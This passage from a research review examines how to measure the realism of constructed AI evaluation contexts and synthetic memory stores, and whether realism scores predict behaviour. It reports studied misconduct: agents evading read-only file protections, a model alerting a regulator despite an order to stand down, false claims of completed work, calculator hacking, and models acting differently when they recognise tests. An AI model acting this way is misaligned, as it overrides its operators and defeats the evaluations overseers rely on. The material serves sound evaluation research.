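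These results are compatible, because the theorems describe how the required sample grows and ignore constant factors. In the setting that Kim, Ramdas and colleagues studied, the accuracy test needs at least 1.77 times as many samples as Hotelling's test. Rosenblatt and colleagues derived a factor of 6.3 from an early draft of that work, but the final version gives 1.77. A test can be optimal in the theorems' sense and still require an evaluator to collect 1,770 logs instead of 1,000. The theorems also provide little assurance about long conversations, which are far more complicated than the distributions they cover.

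Part of the disagreement also comes from how the test decides whether an accuracy is better than chance. Suppose a discriminator detects only one sign, an impossible tool result that occurs in 2% of constructed contexts and in no real ones. Among 500 held-out contexts of each kind, it flags ten, all constructed, so its accuracy is 0.51. By the binomial formula, random guessing would do at least as well 27% of the time. But if the labels were random, the probability that all ten flagged contexts would be constructed is less than 0.1%.

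The binomial formula misses this difference because it allows for chance variation in the number of contexts from each class, which the evaluator has fixed at 500. A half-permutation test keeps those numbers fixed and detects the difference using the same accuracy. The two methods agree when the classifier flags about half of all contexts. Gerber and colleagues find that the best classifier for a test can be one that flags few contexts, nearly all from one class. They recommend training for statistical power instead of accuracy.

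Tests based on predicted probabilities avoid much of the loss. Kim, Lee and Lei measure how far the probabilities are, on average, from the overall share of constructed contexts. With a standard linear classifier on normally distributed data, their test is as powerful as Hotelling's. Cai and colleagues prove that a test based on the log-odds becomes the most powerful possible in large samples if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere. They call this condition strong and artificial.

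A rank test can work with a less accurate classifier than an accuracy test needs, because it uses only the order of the classifier's scores. In *Conformal C2ST*, Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) rank the score of each item in one sample among the scores of items from the other. If the two distributions are the same, every rank is equally likely. In their example, two normal distributions differ by half a standard deviation. As they move the classifier's cutoff away from its best position, the accuracy test quickly loses power, while the rank test loses none. When they instead rotate the boundary until the classifier uses only an irrelevant feature, the rank test fails too, as would any test based on those scores.

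One version of the method draws a fresh set of reference items for every item it tests, which would use up real logs quickly. Another needs no more data than an ordinary C2ST. The older Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher, is also easy to apply to held-out scores. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups and the difference is small, this test needs about two-thirds as many held-out contexts as an accuracy test, or about 410 instead of 620 when the true accuracy is 0.55.

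An evaluator can use the classifier's ranks or probabilities to decide whether constructed contexts differ from real logs, and report its accuracy with a confidence interval to show how large the difference is. If only 40 logs are available, even this approach may detect only large faults. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data is scarce and the analyst can say what the difference is likely to be. For example, an evaluator who suspects that simulated users write overly long messages should compare message lengths directly. The flexible classifier is more useful when there are many logs and nobody knows what is wrong with the constructed contexts.

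## Testing synthetic memory stores

Small samples are a particular problem for memory stores, because even a user with hundreds of sessions has only one store. Stores still need testing, because in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, Gemini was far more sycophantic when given memory profiles than when given the chats behind them. No published study appears to have run a C2ST between real and synthetic memory stores. The closest work is by Mehri and colleagues, whose classifier used descriptions of how users behaved in conversations. The rest of this section therefore proposes a test design, based on two studies of donated ChatGPT data and on recent benchmarks with invented memories.

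### What real stores contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had written 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them, about 32 per person. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something.

About half of the entries describe a state of mind, most often a wish or preference. Some are trivial, such as a note that the user is exploring a concept in Schopenhauer. Others go beyond what the user said, such as the entry "User likes Nirvana" for a user who asked for bands like Nirvana. A language model compared the entries with each user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded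 files that the model could not read.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied a larger donation from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with memory records from 7,051 conversations by 766 users. They argue from a set of examples that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, such as by storing a cough and an evening fever as an ongoing condition. But their counts suggest that ChatGPT saves symptoms less readily than other health details, since symptoms make up 16% of health disclosures in conversations and only 4% in memory. A realistic synthetic store should contain only a few passing symptoms recorded as lasting traits.

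Entries also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, acknowledges that saved memories eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. For example, a note that the user is in Singapore can remain after the trip ends. Neither donation study counts how often entries repeat or contradict one another, so an evaluator would have to measure this in the real sample.

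Software faults affect stores too. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion called Lita, which wrote to its memory 839 times. Entries in the part of memory that held Lita's account of itself were supposed to gain confidence when they overlapped with others by at least three words or word fragments. No two of the 50 entries in the final store shared any words or fragments, so confidence never rose, and the eight entries inserted into every prompt were the oldest ones left. An evaluator who built a store from Lita's design would have inserted the best-established entries instead.

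### How benchmarks build theirs

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories lead models to flatter users or bring up irrelevant facts. A model writes four to six memories and a question, and a search procedure keeps the combinations that most reliably make other models fail. Another model then adds memories that are unrelated to the question and do not interfere with the original ones. The finished sets contain 4 to 16 entries and average 10. Human reviewers check that each set is coherent and plausible. A real store with outdated or badly inferred entries might fail that check. The researchers treat the store as given, regardless of how a product might have produced it.

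Three other benchmarks simulate a user's life and leave the tested memory system to build its own store from the resulting records. Each has ten invented people.

- Memora, which Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Recall to Forgetting*, plans when each fact is added, updated or deleted, then has models write the conversations. Three models check every conversation, and all must agree that it expresses the planned change and adds no untracked facts.
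- Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMem*, generate 15 months of activity in 16 apps. Every change in a user's life needs a stated cause, and a model repairs conflicts such as a temporary habit that never ends.
- RHELM, from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Dialogues*, plans events, decides at random whether they turn out well or badly, updates the user's profile, and periodically removes outdated items.

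These rules make sense for a simulated life, since a person who moves from one city to another no longer lives in the first. But a memory store can easily list both cities as current. If an evaluator used the benchmark's profile as the store, the tested model would get an accurate record of the user, while a deployed model often gets a faulty one.

The amount of remembered information differs as well. Over a simulated quarter, Memora's users average 1,991 sessions, or about 22 a day, with 59 memory operations per 100 sessions. In the donated data of Zaman and Hoque, the median user had 75 conversations in total, and only about 4 in 100 conversations produced a memory record. That memory rate includes users who may have switched memory off and conversations from before the feature existed, so the rate with memory on is higher. Uddin and colleagues wanted a demanding test of memory, and frequent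 changes help provide one, but a discriminator could recognise stores built at this rate from their size alone.

Privacy is one reason researchers build synthetic memory stores. Xie and colleagues say that a real user's history would be the ideal testbed, but that privacy keeps such data out of reach. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a table of ten memory benchmarks that classifies seven as synthetic and three as based on real users. Its own benchmark is one of the three, but it uses Amazon reviews as user histories rather than an assistant's notes.

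In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise the personas and relationships in a month of real conversations with AI characters, then have a model write new dialogue from the summaries without access to the raw chats. This may preserve what users care about, but the model has to invent any detail the summaries omit.

A better way to make a synthetic store is to run the product's own memory system on synthetic conversations, so that the store contains the system's usual mistakes. Outsiders could try to imitate that system. Dash and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on about 87 examples from five users, and its entries had an average similarity of 0.70 to ChatGPT's, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The conversations would still be synthetic, and their faults would carry over into the store.

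### Why the unit is a whole store

Many assistants put the user's entire store into the prompt, so under the same-view rule the discriminator should read all of it. If the product retrieves only a few entries for each conversation, the discriminator should read those entries together.

A test on single entries can miss faults that are obvious in a whole store. Suppose every store has 30 entries, each about either work or home. Each entry has an 80% chance of being about work for half of real users and a 20% chance for the other half. In synthetic stores, the chance is always 50%. Across all users, half of the entries are about work in both collections. If the entries are otherwise alike, no discriminator that reads one entry at a time can achieve an accuracy above 0.5. But one that reads whole stores can label a store synthetic if it has from 10 to 20 work entries. It will correctly label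 about 96% of synthetic stores and 94% of real ones, for an accuracy of 0.95.

Small differences also add up over entries, as they do over turns. If the entries are independent, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.55 on one entry has an accuracy of about 0.75 on a store of 30.

Each synthetic store should have its own persona, because stores built from the same persona are not independent cases, and neither are entries about the same person.

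### Four partial tests

The main test should use everything that the tested model reads. Four partial tests can then help to locate a fault.

| Test | What the discriminator reads | Example of a fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and dates | The number of entries, their dates and their topics | Every store has about ten entries, written at even intervals |
| Entry text | The words of all entries, pooled | No entry is trivial or badly inferred |
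| Relations between entries | How many pairs repeat, update or contradict each other | A new job always replaces the old one |
| Fit with the conversation | The store and the conversation it accompanies | The user always brings up something in the store |

A random forest suits the counts because it can learn rules like the one in the work-and-home example, where a middling count indicates a synthetic store. For the relations test, a language model can label every pair of entries. A store of 32 entries has 496 pairs, and the classifier uses only the number of pairs with each label. The evaluator can check this test by randomly swapping entries between real users' stores, keeping each store the same size. Every entry is still real, but the stores should now contain contradictions, such as two home towns. If the classifier cannot tell the swapped stores from the originals, it would probably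 miss incoherent synthetic stores too.

To test whether a memory store fits its conversation, the evaluator needs the store as it stood when the conversation began. A store exported later may include facts that the user first mentioned in that conversation, which would make real pairs of stores and conversations fit too well. The evaluator can avoid this by dropping all entries written after the conversation started. Updates are harder to undo because the earlier version of a rewritten entry may no longer exist.

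Comparing the store with older conversations that the tested model cannot read is an audit of the pipeline, not part of the realism score. It is still useful because a store whose entries all have clear support is cleaner than the ones Dash and colleagues examined. The judge needs the same amount of history for real and synthetic entries, because the amount can change the rating. On a five-point scale of support, donated entries averaged 3.4 when the judge read only the latest message and 4.25 when it read the user's full history.

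### A sample of 400 stores

Suppose the evaluator has 200 real stores and 200 synthetic ones, each from a different person or persona, and holds out half of each set. With 200 held-out stores, the accuracy threshold is about 0.56, and the power formula gives an 89% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 0.60.

This applies to one test chosen in advance. If the evaluator ran all four partial tests and reported a difference whenever any one succeeded, false alarms would be more common. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the four raises each threshold to about 0.58 and lowers the power to 73%. Restoring the power to 89% would take about 290 held-out stores. It is simpler to base the verdict on the main test and use the partial ones only for diagnosis.

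The 65 users with memories in the study by Dash and colleagues would be too few. With 65 synthetic stores to match and half of each set held out, the test would have only about 49% power to detect a true accuracy of 0.60. The 766 users in the larger donation would be enough. However, both studies recovered memories from records of ChatGPT writing them, which can include entries that the user or the system later deleted. The evaluator should either apply the deletions or compare these records with the same kind of record from the synthetic pipeline.

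With only 200 stores for training, word counts and simple numeric features are a safer choice than a large fine-tuned model. The real-versus-real control could compare donors from different countries or periods, with the same number of stores.

The same design would work for the notes that a coding agent keeps about a project, with one project's complete notes as the unit.

### Privacy and redaction

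Memory stores concentrate personal information that is scattered across many chats. Dash and colleagues found personal data in the entries of 91% of participants, and health information in those of 35%. Researchers who share real stores therefore have to redact them, and a discriminator can use the redactions to tell real stores from synthetic ones.

The software that Zaman and Hoque describe replaces names and places with generic markers. Suppose such markers appear in 63% of real stores, the share of participants whose names Dash and colleagues found in memory, while synthetic stores contain invented names. A discriminator that labels stores with a marker real and all others synthetic would have an accuracy of about 0.82 without learning anything else. Running the synthetic stores through the same software removes most of this cue.

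Redaction can also hide real faults. If one entry places the user in Lagos and another in Porto, redaction replaces both cities with the same marker and the contradiction disappears. Replacing each name with a consistent substitute within a store would preserve the contradiction, but a distinctive combination of job, illness and family might still identify the person.

It is safer to label, on the donor's own computer or inside the company, how entries relate to each other, and to release only the counts. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes such an index, which lists how many entries in each category are active, superseded, retracted or expired, without revealing any facts. The index is enough for much of the counts test, but not for judging the text.

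### Differences between memory systems

A memory store reflects the system that wrote it as well as the user. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024 and a year later added a background process that draws on past chats. The version announced in June 2026 revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. A classifier could probably distinguish stores from before and after this change even if they described the same people. Synthetic stores should therefore imitate one specific version and be compared with real stores from that version.

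Outsiders can hardly run this test on the current ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026 and studied the older saved memories. By September, OpenAI had replaced the default list of entries with a summary, and as far as the researchers know, exports no longer contain the entries. They also found no memory field in their own exports from Claude or Gemini. For now, testing against current stores requires the company's cooperation or users willing to copy out what their assistant shows them. The summary users see may differ from what the model receives.

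Some memory systems never record that a user has withdrawn a fact. The index in *Knowing the Store* marks such a field as one the system cannot express, which is different from a count of zero. If stores come from several systems and the evaluator enters zero in both cases, a classifier may learn to recognise the memory software and label stores by it. The evaluator should leave the field out of both samples unless the tested model can see it.

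## Whether a realism score predicts the tested model's behaviour

Evaluators want to know how the tested model will behave in deployment, but a realism score only describes contexts. A trained classifier may detect a constructed context that the tested model does not recognise. The model may also recognise a constructed context and still act as it would in real use. Or a detail in the context may change the model's behaviour even though the model does not recognise the test. Evaluators therefore need to measure separately whether a classifier detects the context, whether the model recognises it and how the model behaves.

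### Detection, recognition and behaviour

After Ahlqvist and colleagues had used eleven rounds of revision to make their audits more realistic, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the audit as more realistic than a real transcript in 83% of pairs. A rate so far above 50% means that the two kinds of transcript differed in ways a classifier could have detected, but Haiku usually picked the wrong one as more realistic.

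A difference can also affect a model's internal state without showing in its replies. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. These are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of the text. The probe they chose separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The 0.82 is somewhat inflated because they picked the best layer of the model using the same prompts. In four tests of deception, the probe classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as tests. They did not check whether Llama behaved differently on those prompts.

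Experiments have produced mixed results on how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark results. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about evaluation made models take fewer covert actions. These experiments used different models and behaviours, so the results may all be right. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. Kissane and colleagues made their debugging audits much more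 realistic without changing how often the model cheated.

When recognition does matter, its effect depends on what the model believes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) discusses this for simulated security tests, where a model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it thinks the internet services it reaches are simulated, but less if it recognises a test of its alignment. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy of 0.9 whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is too high or too low.

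Behaviour can differ even if the model never considers whether it is in a test. In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks with the same agent. The simulated users volunteered more information and objected less, which can make a task easier whatever the agent believes about the user. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that models that have learned about evaluations in training may also behave more safely without ever mentioning a test.

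A single sentence in the context can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a coding agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. The three tested models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. When the project's instructions said not to edit such files or change their permissions, two of the models never tried, and Kimi K3 tried in 13% of audits. Suppose half of real projects with read-only files have this rule, and a construction pipeline always leaves it out. The two models that always followed the rule would then try to get around the protection in about 90% of constructed contexts and 45% of real ones. A classifier that reads sessions of 200,000 tokens could easily miss this one-sentence difference.

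### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The largest comparison of realism and behaviour is the deployment simulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams and colleagues tested the replay method described earlier with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. A new model replied to an older model's conversations, and automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of fault, such as harassment or false claims about using tools. The share of replies with a fault was the forecast for the rate after release, which the same graders then measured.

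As the first section described, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.12% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests. A trained classifier might still find a difference between the replayed and production conversations. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this comparison, whereas a real forecast uses an older model's conversations.

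Across three releases and 20 faults, the forecasts correlated strongly with the actual rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Much of this correlation arises because some faults are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming that every fault would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Individual faults, shown here per 100,000 replies, are more informative:

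| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. It underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, and predicted that the rate would fall when it actually rose.

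The researchers registered their hypotheses before the release. They expected the simulation to be more accurate than a forecast of no change, but on average it was not (p = 0.66). They also compared it with forecasts from Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI collection of real user prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The simulation's forecasts were closer for six of nine faults (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. When a fault's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

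Every Challenging Prompt came from a real user, so a judge that reads the prompts one at a time should find nothing artificial about them. The collection probably still predicts the tested model's behaviour poorly, because it contains far too many difficult requests.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own production conversations. Because these prefixes matched production, any remaining difference in behaviour had to come mainly from the software around the model. They traced most of the error on calculator hacking to the replay environment. They suspect that their system for generating replies differed from the production system, a problem they have since fixed. OpenAI also published estimates from production-like traffic in its system card for GPT-5.5.

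Real prefixes from the wrong kind of use can also give poor forecasts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation for five OpenAI models with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. But few WildChat conversations involve agents, and the errors for the six faults most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as for the others.

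Conversely, contexts that models easily recognise as tests can still rank models well. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for misaligned behaviour in models' replies to WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri's invented scenarios. The two rankings shared 11 models and ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. They suggest that both methods may measure a general safety tendency, or that Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination rather than the dangerous behaviour it targets. An evaluator who only wants to compare models may need less realism than one who wants to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

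### Simulated tools and what parity means

Williams and colleagues also replayed coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees, drawing on about 120,000 of them. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and served as the judge. Access to resources such as the original session and codebase raised the simulation's win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%.

The researchers had used AI agents to tune both prompts over eight rounds, alternately revising the simulator's prompt to fool the judge and the judge's prompt to catch the simulator. Parity is harder to reach with a judge improved this way than with an unchanged one. But the process also optimised the simulator to fool this particular judge, and because the two are the same model, they may share blind spots. The gain from the added resources is more informative than the final score, since each resource also helped on its own.

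When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This supports using the simulator to forecast that behaviour, even if some classifier could recognise its output as simulated.

### Detecting and resisting prefilled turns

Evaluators can measure recognition and behaviour in the same trial when they use prefilled histories. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered consistently in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. They counted it as resistance if the model returned to its usual preference, and as detection if the model said, when asked afterwards, that it had not written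 all of its earlier output.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had really written. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text, was therefore 55% to 68%. Detection and resistance came apart in 32% to 40% of trials:

| Place of the inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
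|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance also depended on different cues. When another model had rewritten the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. All eight models tested resisted far more often when the text opposed their preference than when it agreed. A model may therefore resist by returning to its usual answer, without noticing that anyone has changed its output.

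Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. With the strongest prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. In another experiment, they replaced turns in ordinary conversations and only asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

These results make it harder to interpret tests of whether a model will continue misconduct it appears to have begun. A model that stops may be well behaved, or it may be reacting to text it did not write. Asking the model who wrote the text is not enough to tell which, since Opus 4.5 often resisted inserted text even when it did not detect the insertion.

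### Critique refinement and DISH

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues reported two methods that made audits more realistic and changed how models behaved in them. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like deployment. In the main experiment, the auditor revised four drafts in parallel, twice each, and the copy chose among them. Two other models scored the finished audits for concerning behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and drastic action without permission.

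| Tested model | Win rate without refinement | Win rate with refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding agent. In coding scenarios, it raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The increases for three other models were too small to rule out chance. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model. With DISH alone, the models mentioned being tested about as often as before, so a higher win rate did not reduce their suspicion by this measure. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

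Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that the rise under critique refinement may have occurred in Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 because models behave better when they recognise a test, and the refined audits showed their usual behaviour. But they also found that refinement changed the scenarios. Simulated users stated harmful aims less openly and applied less pressure, and opportunities for misconduct built up more slowly. The audits also became longer. The share reaching the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

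In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the original audit, it found that the station had reported false figures to the regulator. It alerted the regulator, then did so again later despite an order to stand down. In the refined audit, emissions stayed within the limits, nobody gave such an order, and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the other decisions to management. The refined audit gave GPT-5.5 less reason to take drastic action, whether or not it suspected a test.

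The refined audits gave the Claude models different opportunities to misbehave. In a scenario about an illegal drug market, Sonnet 4.6 refused to help when the system prompt openly described the market, but when the refined prompt looked like an ordinary shop's, it searched for sellers and objected only a turn later. In the refined audits, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done work it had not done, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. The original audits were too short and offered too few tools for this to happen.

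When the researchers looked only at refined audits that had followed the original instructions closely, GPT-5.5's score still fell by almost the same amount. This rules out the explanation that the auditor had abandoned the scenario, but smaller changes, such as the missing order to stand down, could still explain the drop. To isolate the effect of realism, an evaluator would have to keep the decisive events, the pressure and the length the same, and change only features such as wording and tool output.

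One weakness of the win rates is that the tested model helped refine the audits and then judged them. This is reasonable if the evaluator wants audits that this model will not recognise, but the audits may still have faults that another classifier could detect. A model could also use its role to steer the audit towards situations where it behaves well, although the researchers saw no sign of this.

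Another experiment in the same paper shows how selection can inflate a realism score. The auditor explored several branches of each scenario, and the researchers kept the branch with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected branches won 25.8% of the comparisons used to choose them but only 17.6% of separate comparisons, while ordinary audits won 8.9%. For Opus 4.8, the selected branches' win rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6% in separate comparisons, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits, so the apparent improvement was noise.

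### Comparing behaviour directly

A direct validation would compare how often the tested model shows a behaviour in real contexts and constructed contexts that imitate them. Jain and colleagues did this for sycophancy, but no published study appears to have done it for many construction methods while also measuring a classifier's accuracy on each. Lim and Neo found misbehaviour rates from 1% to 94% in audits that the judge could hardly distinguish from their real source sessions, but without matching deployment data, an evaluator cannot tell whether those rates are accurate.

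A validation could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a state that occurs in deployment, such as a coding agent whose credential has just failed, and collect real prefixes that end in that state.
2. Construct contexts for the same state, with similar tasks, instructions and lengths, and the same opportunity to misbehave.
3. Have the same model continue both sets, using the same software and tools.
4. Have a grader that does not know the source of each context label the behaviour, and check a sample of its labels by hand.
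5. Report both rates and a confidence interval for their difference, allowing for contexts that share a user, project or scenario.

The evaluator should also record how often the model had an opportunity to misbehave. In several of Lim and Neo's audits about a colleague's credential, the agent never found the credential, so it could not misuse it. If this happened more often in constructed contexts than in real ones, the measured rate of misuse would be too low even if the model behaved identically whenever it had the opportunity.

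If the tested model is already in use, the evaluator can also compare its behaviour in replayed real contexts with its behaviour in the original logs. A difference suggests that the replay software affects the model's behaviour, while a difference between replayed real contexts and constructed ones suggests that the construction does.

The sample size needed depends on how common the behaviour is. With 80% power, an evaluator needs about 350 independent contexts of each kind to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 40%, but about 67,000 of each to distinguish 35 cases in 100,000 from 70.

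This comparison can support using contexts that fail a C2ST. If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.98, the bound based on total variation distance allows almost any difference in behaviour, but the measured rates may differ by only two percentage points. That result would apply only to the behaviour and model tested. The overall rates can also agree by accident, for example if constructed contexts make a model too compliant with polite users and too cautious with rude ones. The evaluator should therefore compare the rates within such groups too.

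The evaluator can also measure recognition by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation made after it has replied, whether the context looked constructed. Asking beforehand could change the behaviour. If the model behaves differently mainly in the contexts it recognises as constructed, recognition may be the cause, though those contexts may also differ in other ways. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can test this further. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

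Validating one pipeline shows whether a behaviour occurs at the same rate in its contexts as in deployment, but not whether realism scores predict behaviour in general. To test that, researchers would have to compare the two rates for many pipelines, for example ten with classifier accuracies between 0.60 and 0.99. If the pipelines with lower accuracies also had smaller differences between the rates, evaluators could use accuracy to choose among new pipelines. Otherwise, they could still use the classifier to find faults, but would need to check behaviour separately for each pipeline.
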